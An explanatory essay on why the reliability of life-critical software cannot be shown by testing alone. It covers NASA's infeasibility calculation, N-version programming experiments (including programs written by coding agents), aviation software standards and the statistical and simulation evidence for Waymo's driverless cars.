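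## NASA's calculation of how long life-critical software must be tested

No enemy is trying to defeat an airliner's flight controls, and engineers can test them on real flights before selling the aircraft. But engineers can't test the software for long enough to show that it meets the usual limit for a flight-critical function, which is one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing it would take to measure such a low failure rate. They concluded that no practical amount would be enough, and that the two best-known shortcuts did not help.

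### From random inputs to ten billion hours

A flight-control program repeats the same calculation ten or more times a second, each time on new sensor readings. Its failures are random only because its inputs are, so Butler and Finelli gave every input the same small probability p of causing a failure. If the program receives K inputs an hour, it gets through t hours only by handling all Kt of them correctly. The probability of at least one failure is

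P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − exp(−pKt),

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The product pK is the failure rate per hour, and 1/pK is the average time to a failure.

NASA's calculation starts from a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour flight. This corresponds to a failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so a tester would expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours for the first failure. At ten inputs a second, the program may fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion.

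Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The copies must receive different inputs, because identical programs given the same inputs fail together. Butler and Finelli thought that such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies. Their requirement is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. Even under the looser limit, 10,000 copies would need 11 years of testing to produce one failure on average, and a single failure is a very poor basis for estimating a rate.

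### Passing without a failure

Engineers would rather see no failures at all. Suppose the true failure rate is λ per hour. The program then has a probability of exp(−λT) of surviving a test of T hours by luck. An engineer who wants confidence C that the rate is below λ must make the test long enough to reduce this probability to 1 − C. Solving exp(−λT) = 1 − C gives the zero-failure bound:

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

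To show with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a test must run for about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years, without a failure. This is −ln(0.01), about 4.6, divided by the failure rate. At 95 percent confidence, the test must still run for 3 billion hours. The same formula, with miles in place of hours, gives the distances that driverless cars would have to cover.

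This bound describes how often a bad program would pass the test. Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini asked in 1993 what somebody should believe about a program that has passed. Suppose the assessor starts from ignorance and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives each rate λ a weight proportional to exp(−λt₀), so high rates lose most of their weight. Averaging the probability of surviving another t hours over these weights gives

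P(survive t more hours) = ∫ exp(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of surviving another year. Reducing the chance of failure on the next 10-hour flight to one in a billion again takes about 10¹⁰ hours.

Another common way to represent ignorance gives more weight to low failure rates. It raises the one half to 0.71 and halves the 10¹⁰ hours, which is still far too long to test. An assessor who is already confident in the software can need far less testing, but only because of that confidence. In the simplest version of the mathematics, prior belief counts as failure-free hours already observed. If a team can test for 10,000 hours, nearly all of the ten billion must come from prior belief.

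### Extrapolating from the bugs already removed

Programs usually fail often at first, then less often as programmers fix them. Engineers use reliability growth models to fit a curve to this improvement and extend it, hoping to estimate the current failure rate without waiting for another failure.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan. After the first repair, one program failed on 98 percent of its inputs. After the sixth, it failed on 0.077 percent. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the six failure probabilities, which implied that each repair made failures about four times rarer. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and at ten inputs a second a tester would need about 340,000 years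 to find it. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The straight line was also optimistic, since each of the program's last three repairs had cut its failure probability by less than half. Littlewood found the same pattern of diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing, a growth model put the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures, the testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure had less than quadrupled. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

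A growth curve also assumes that the latest repair introduced no new fault, which only more running could confirm.

### Voting between separately written programs

Aircraft designers protect against broken hardware by installing spares. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer.

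Taking the majority answer of three programs makes failure much less likely if the programs fail independently. If each program fails on one input in a million, the probability that at least two fail together, making the majority wrong, is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one input a second, the system would fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Testers could measure each program's own failure rate fairly quickly, but without independence those measurements are compatible with an hourly probability of system failure anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

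John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), with 27 students at two universities on opposite coasts of the United States. Working alone, each student wrote a program for a simplified missile defence system that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

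Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under one percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent level, with a result about 100 standard deviations from the expected number.

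Some students had made the same mistake. The specification required checking whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180° if that point is in the middle and 0° if it is at an end. These students forgot one of the two possibilities. One of their programs failed 37 times, and another failed 231 times, including all 37 of those cases.

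Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and every program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one percent of all inputs. Two programs fail together on one input in 1,000, because the first fails only on hard inputs, and the second has a 10 percent chance of failing on those too. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one input in 10,000.

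### The dispute over the student programs

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students said that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of the real method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, described a process with strict rules to keep teams apart and encourage them to write different programs. In its own experiment, his group used six programming languages and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before accepting the programs.

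In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a voting system needs its programs to fail at different times, and that different faults can still cause failures on the same input. The critics had counted faults but published no test of whether programs failed independently. The critics' 64-page specification had also settled so many design details that the programs could hardly differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had since also rejected independence.

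Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, because anyone who multiplies failure probabilities together needs evidence that the failures are independent, and their critics had none. The critics were right to question the experiment's scale, since no program was longer than about 1,000 lines and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson had admitted in 1986 that their result might not extend to other programs.

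Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment: the average program failed on 700 cases in a million, and the average group of three failed on 40. The published failure counts imply that a group of three independent programs would have failed on about one. The experiment is therefore evidence against calculating reliability as if programs fail independently, but it is also quite good evidence that checking a program against others is worthwhile.

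Aircraft need such low failure rates that no experiment could justify assuming that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent. They would then calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

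Coding agents have made it easy to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 different AI models, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, but by the zero-failure bound, a million tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about five in a million inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that groups of five AI-written programs achieved 44 percent of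 the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when the same model wrote every program.

### Systems that act rarely

Some life-critical systems are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli's argument depends on a program having to handle hundreds of thousands of inputs on each flight. If the program receives few inputs, each of them can have a higher chance of failure, and testers can run them one after another without the long waits in between. For a test that takes a tenth of a second per input, the paper gives these times for the same requirement:

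| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually need more than a tenth of a second per input, and that checking the answer also takes time. Still, the table applies to real systems such as reactor protection systems, which act only when something goes wrong and have a required probability of failure per demand. Showing with 99 percent confidence that this probability is below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test of that size on the Sizewell B software after it was licensed. The original requirement was one in 10,000, but Littlewood reports that the experts who assessed the software thought their earlier evidence supported only one in 1,000, which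 turned out to be enough for the plant.

Faster testing extends this approach to other small programs. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) tested a control algorithm in military service at 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, 32 cores could run 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes. If all were passed, this would show with 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a million. Ashmore noted that a program taking three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals has only 2²⁷ possible inputs, so the same machine could try them all in less than four hours. He accepted that a program running continuously would need millions of hours of testing.

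These numbers are reliable only to the extent that the tests match real use. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe a customer with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, which by the formula is easily enough to support a failure rate below one in ten million per hour. But some software has a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination never occurs in the logs but sometimes occurs in the new application, the new system will fail far more often than the calculation predicts. They wrote that the pattern of inputs therefore has to be identical in both uses, which is almost impossible to show for an operating system.

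### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the program has no faults. Simple, carefully checked programs sometimes have none. Conservative Bayesian methods take this possibility into account while making worst-case assumptions about everything else.

Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a program is free of dangerous faults, and makes no assumption about how often it fails otherwise. Let x be the probability that a faulty version survives t hours. The probability that the program is faulty, survives the first t hours and fails in the next t is (1 − θ)x(1 − x). This can't exceed (1 − θ)/4, because x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half. The probability of surviving the first t hours is at least θ. So after t hours without a failure,

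P(failure in the next t hours) ≤ (1 − θ) / 4θ.

If θ, the probability that the software is perfect, is 0.9, the chance of failure is at most 2.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for the assessor who started from ignorance. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures in airliners to be "extremely improbable", which it defines, as quoted by Knight and Leveson, to mean that none is expected in the life of the whole fleet. A 90 percent probability of perfection gives at least a 90 percent chance that the software will cause no such failure in the fleet's life, even before any testing.

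It helps much less with a numerical target. A similar calculation, with θ still at 0.9, shows that reducing the risk on the next 10-hour flight to one in a billion would take about 400 million failure-free hours. That is one twenty-fifth of ten billion, but still far too many for a test programme. The assessor also has to justify the 90 percent, which requires a proof, an exhaustive analysis or a record of similar programs that turned out to have no faults.

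A backup system makes the figure easier to defend. Sizewell B has a main protection system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Littlewood suggested multiplying the probability that the main system fails on a demand by the probability that the backup contains a fault. If these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², the pair would fail on at most one demand in a million. He assumed that the two probabilities are independent. This is much more plausible than assuming that two programs fail independently, because the backup either has a fault or does not, regardless of which demand arrives.

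### The record of computerised aircraft

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers interpret the pilot's commands and move the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire aircraft have been very safe, and Littlewood acknowledged in 2000 that the service records of recent airliners had shown their makers' claims beforehand to be correct. He distinguished achieving high reliability from demonstrating it before use, and Butler and Finelli's calculation is only about demonstrating it.

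A record of safe flight is strong but limited evidence that software is reliable. Suppose 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years, and the software causes no catastrophe. By the zero-failure bound, those 300 million hours support a catastrophic failure rate below about 1.5 in 100 million per hour, at 99 percent confidence. No laboratory test could support a rate that low. To support a rate of one in a billion per hour, the same fleet would have to fly for about 150 years without a catastrophe, and the software's makers would have changed it many times by then.

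An aircraft's service record may be weak evidence that a new function is safe, as Boeing's 737 MAX shows. The 737 had been flying for about fifty years when Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. Pilots still controlled most of the aircraft through conventional linkages. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

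The software met its requirements. Boeing had allowed MCAS to act on one sensor, and to act again after the pilots had countered it, assuming they would recognise the fault within seconds and switch off the motor that MCAS was using. A tester checking the software against those requirements would have marked every fatal command as correct, however long the test. Flight simulations with a broken sensor and unprepared pilots might have exposed the mistake, because the tester would have judged what happened to the aircraft.

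The A320 recall is more direct evidence about the fly-by-wire record. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring passengers, and the pilots diverted to Tampa. Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls, and that about 6,000 aircraft needed an immediate fix. For most, the fix was to restore an earlier version of the software in one flight-control computer, which took a few hours. Others needed new hardware.

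Nobody died, and the airlines completed most of the work within days, so the recall is little evidence that fly-by-wire is unsafe. But the remedy implies that the newer software was more vulnerable than the version it replaced. The A320 had flown for 37 years, mostly with other versions, so its service record was weaker evidence about this one than it seemed.

### What aviation standards require instead

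Aviation regulators do not require manufacturers to measure the failure rate of flight software. The committee that wrote the 1992 standard DO-178B considered numerical requirements but decided that the available methods could not give trustworthy results, according to a passage Littlewood quotes. The standard's 2011 successor, DO-178C, takes the same approach. Manufacturers classify software by the worst effect of its failure, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence they must produce about the development process.

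For Level A, they must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and people other than the developers must verify much of the work. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program permits reverse thrust if there is weight on the wheels and either the left or the right wheels are turning. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

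| Weight on wheels | Left wheels turning | Right wheels turning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Permitted |
| No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Permitted |

The first two rows differ only in the weight, the first and third only in the left wheels, and the last two only in the right wheels. These tests would catch the error if a programmer left out the right wheels, but they would miss the mistake at Warsaw, where the wheels were on the ground but not turning, because the third row lists the wrong behaviour as the expected answer.

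Littlewood objected that good practice is necessary but that nobody has shown it is enough to keep failures down to one in a billion hours. There was surprisingly little data on how reliable the software from any given process was, and even good data would describe only the average program. Ladkin and Littlewood found the same gap in IEC 61508, a general industrial standard that sets a target failure rate for a safety function but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets its share of that rate.

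Leaving out the software's failure rate can also distort decisions about the rest of the aircraft. In an example by Ashmore, a program and a mechanical device back each other up, and a third component has no backup. The mechanical device has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third component 10⁻⁵. Analysts who don't want to estimate the software's rate sometimes enter an absurdly low figure, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third component look like the only thing worth improving. If the evidence for the software supports only 10⁻², the backed-up pair fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as the third component, so the engineers should have worked on the pair instead.

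## Driverless cars, road miles and simulated miles

Human drivers set a much lower safety standard than airliners do. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 3.7 million hours or so, roughly 270 times the rate aviation tolerates for a flight-critical function. A large fleet of driverless cars can cover such distances, so its operators can measure some risks that aircraft makers can't.

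### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

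Many safe fleets would fail this test. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, with a 5 percent chance of having none. A fleet twice as safe would still average 1.5 deaths, with only a 22 percent chance of having none. A fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, and a fleet with two needs about 580 million.

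It takes much longer to show that driverless cars are slightly safer than human drivers, because chance can hide a small difference. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the fleet 43, a difference of 11. The fleet's total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √43, or 6.6. Claiming with 95 percent confidence that the fleet is safer requires a total about 1.645 standard deviations, or 11 deaths, below 54. The fleet's expected total is right at that threshold, so a 5-billion-mile test has only about an even chance of detecting the improvement.

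The general formula is

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ))²,

where n is the number of miles, λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. For 95 percent confidence z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement z₂ is 0.842. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the miles. An improvement of 5 percent would take 215 billion miles to show. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need far less driving:

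| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20 percent better, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The death rate with human drivers, against which driverless cars are compared, also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting their occupants in crashes.

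Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that driverless cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them. This was clearly true of the fleets they knew. Google's 55 cars, for example, had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's project became Waymo, a taxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its published rates imply these totals:

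| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals assume the human rate is known exactly and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's count. Even the cautious end of each interval is a large improvement on human drivers. Three serious crashes would normally be far too few to support a conclusion, but they are enough here because human drivers would have had 58.

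The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault.

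Other differences are harder to adjust for. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't account for the time of day. None of its five areas gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

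Waymo produced or helped to produce all of these comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a more independent one in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, whereas people often don't report real crashes. The institute's researchers therefore kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which were 22 percent of 736. In about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 81 percent for crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure.

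The results varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where it had driven little. TechSpot noted that a higher share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. Taxis may do more of their driving at night, so this does not mean Waymo's cars are worse than people in the dark.

The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and the others don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company by comparing only the mix of crash types, but a company's cars could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

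### Too few miles for deaths

There is now enough data to show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious crashes than average drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because its cars have not driven far enough to detect a difference.

Waymo's mileage has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

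RAND's estimate of billions of miles was for demonstrating a modest improvement, however. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80 percent, a statistical test over 580 million miles would have a nearly 90 percent chance of showing that they beat the national rate. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that distance in about a year and a half. But fewer serious injuries may not mean proportionately fewer deaths. A driving system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that makes it hit something at full speed.

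Results for single cities should be read with similar care. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta. In the data CleanTechnica describes, human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes there, and Waymo had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of also having none.

### When the software changes

These miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much harm the fleet has prevented so far, but the pooled data are weaker evidence about the next version, which might contain a new fault.

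Suppose a version is in use for four weeks and drives 16 million miles. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, so the company would soon notice if the new version were as bad as they are. Human drivers would have only 3.4 serious crashes. If the new version had none, this would just about show it was better than human drivers, but if it had even one, the company couldn't be sure. The human average for deaths would be about 0.17, so a record of no deaths would be almost no evidence that the new version was safer.

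Miles driven before a software update can still count as evidence of safety if there is good reason to think the update made the software no worse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite Bayesian methods for carrying evidence over in this way. The reason for thinking the software is no worse has to come from something other than the old miles, and for a driverless car it comes largely from simulation.

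### From replay to invented scenes

The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive. Each car logs what its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) measure. Engineers feed the log to the new software and compare its decisions with what the car did. This works until the new software does something different. If the simulated car brakes earlier, its cameras should see the street from another position, and the recorded car behind, which didn't slow down, will drive through it. Engineers then need a model of the scene that they can view from any position, and models of other road users that react to the car.

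Waymo used reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its simulated car in the place of one of the vehicles. The simulated car avoided every collision when it replaced the vehicle that started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the one that had to respond. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights would not start many of the crashes that people do, which makes the first result less surprising. The study could not include crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

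Engineers then vary the scene. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second. If the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it stops in 19.5 metres. On a wet road where it can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 29 metres. Engineers can run thousands of combinations of speed, distance and grip to find the point at which the car can no longer avoid the pedestrian, and to check whether the software does as well as physics allows.

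A high failure rate in such tests may be a poor guide to performance on the road, because engineers deliberately choose difficult scenes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report 94 percent accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers will report 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 percent. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the results to match the real proportions.

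Importance sampling uses the same correction to study rare events. Engineers make dangerous situations common in the simulator, then give each result less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash probability from N runs is

(1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), adding up only the runs that end in a crash.

For example, suppose the driver ahead brakes violently in one encounter out of 100,000, and the simulated car crashes in 2 percent of those encounters and in no others. The true probability of a crash is then 2 in 10 million. With ordinary sampling, engineers would need about 500 million simulated encounters to see 100 crashes. If they make the driver brake violently in half of all runs, they need only 10,000 runs. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated probability is 100 × 0.00002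 / 10,000, which is again 2 in 10 million.

This saves an enormous amount of testing, but the estimate is only as accurate as the figure of one in 100,000 for how often drivers brake that hard. If they actually do so ten times as often, the estimate will be ten times too low, however many runs the engineers do. The estimate also leaves out any situation that the simulator never generates.

Simulation is much better at showing that a driving system is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 basic skills they tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found previously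 unknown dangerous situations. A simulator would have to be very unrealistic for a result like that to be wrong, but a small error could easily change whether a much better car appears safer than human drivers.

The newest simulators generate scenes using a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a car's sensors will register next, depending on how the car moves. Waymo announced one in February 2026, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces matching camera and lidar data. Its demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant. Such a model can expose the driving software to things the fleet has never encountered, but it can't reliably estimate how often they occur. Engineers also can't check its physics by reading its code, because it learned that physics from recordings.

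### Checking the simulator against the road

Simulated sensors may work better than real ones. Low sun and dirty lenses degrade real camera images, and real lidar picks up reflections from rain. Engineers can test for this by recording a scene on a track, rebuilding it in the simulator and running the same detection software on both. If the software detects the real pedestrian at 40 metres and the simulated one at 60, the simulator makes the car look safer than it is.

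A check that pools all conditions can miss poor performance in one of them. Suppose a detector overlooks one pedestrian in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 100 in heavy rain, and heavy rain accounts for 1 percent of encounters. The overall rate is about one in 5,000, which hides the much higher rate in heavy rain. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) therefore keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, along with a measure of how much evidence supports it. Some of the evidence can come from shadow mode, in which new software processes real sensor data on the road without controlling the car.

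Other people's reactions are harder to simulate. If simulated drivers always brake to let a car merge, software that forces its way into traffic will look safe. Engineers can fit models of these reactions to recorded traffic and check that they reproduce the usual gaps, speeds and near misses. But recordings contain very few crashes, so they provide the least data about what people do in the last second before one.

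The designers may also leave out a situation altogether. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and cars stood still in the road. The backlog resembled the queue of expired leases at AWS. Simulating one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, which arose from hundreds of cars sending requests at the same time.

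The best overall check is to predict how often a new version will crash and then compare the prediction with its actual crash rate. Waymo uses its road data in roughly this way after release, to check its process for deciding that a version is ready. This works well for minor crashes because they are common, but a simulator's prediction about deaths is almost as hard to check as the death rate itself. Simulating the software also doesn't cover the whole car. When the newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

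### What the logs leave out

Road data can also mislead if they lack detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that watches the main driving software and either allows its plan or intervenes, for instance by braking. Their made-up log includes two errors within a few decisions. The monitor intervenes unnecessarily when the car is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres a second, and wrongly does nothing when the car is 20.9 metres away and closing at the same speed.

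In one example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records four failures but not their type, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four. The usual 95 percent upper limit on the rate of missed dangers would be 6 per 100,000 decisions if there were none, 13 if there were two and 18 if there were four. An assessor who wrongly assumed that all four failures were false alarms would claim a limit of 6, about half the correct figure of 13.

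Using conservative Bayesian methods, Salako and Muhammad found that apparently cautious ways of handling incomplete failure data can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Their result is a good reason to record the type of each failure when it happens.

Even a detailed log does not always show which decisions were right. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Somebody has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted. Errors in the simulator then carry over into the road data. Salako and Muhammad's analysis leaves out these errors by assuming that the decisions are labelled correctly.

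### How regulators judge a simulator

Regulators have started to accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can justify the simulator. UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. It lets manufacturers use simulation for situations that are hard to stage on a track or road, but they must show that the results agree with physical tests. The UN's vehicle forum has since worked on rules for automated driving generally. Its guidelines combine simulation with track tests, drives in real traffic, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of the cars in use.

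The guidelines list five properties for assessing a simulator's credibility. Capability is what it can model, and accuracy is how well it reproduces real measurements. Correctness is whether its code and data are sound. Usability concerns the training and experience its users need, and fitness for purpose is whether it suits the particular car and the conditions where that car will drive. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar assessment.

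To satisfy the assessors, a manufacturer records who built each part of the simulator, which version it used and where the data came from. It then checks the code for mistakes and finds out which inputs affect the results most. It runs the same manoeuvres in the simulator and on a track, and compares measurements such as stopping distance. Finally, it estimates the remaining uncertainty and states the conditions in which the simulator is valid, since a good match on dry roads does not entitle it to use the simulator for icy ones.

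This is a sensible way to judge a simulator, and stricter than asking how many simulated miles a company has driven. But it relies on physical measurements, and manufacturers most want to use simulation where there are none. The requirement to monitor cars in use is therefore as important as the credibility assessment.

### Waymo and the school buses

The United States has no such approval system. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off and had its stop arm out, which required all traffic to wait.

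The school district in Austin then reported 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. At least five happened after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct their software again.

Any list of test scenes for American streets would include a stopped school bus, but buses stop at many angles and in many kinds of traffic. Waymo's testing before release evidently missed some combination that mattered, and its testing of the first update also missed something.

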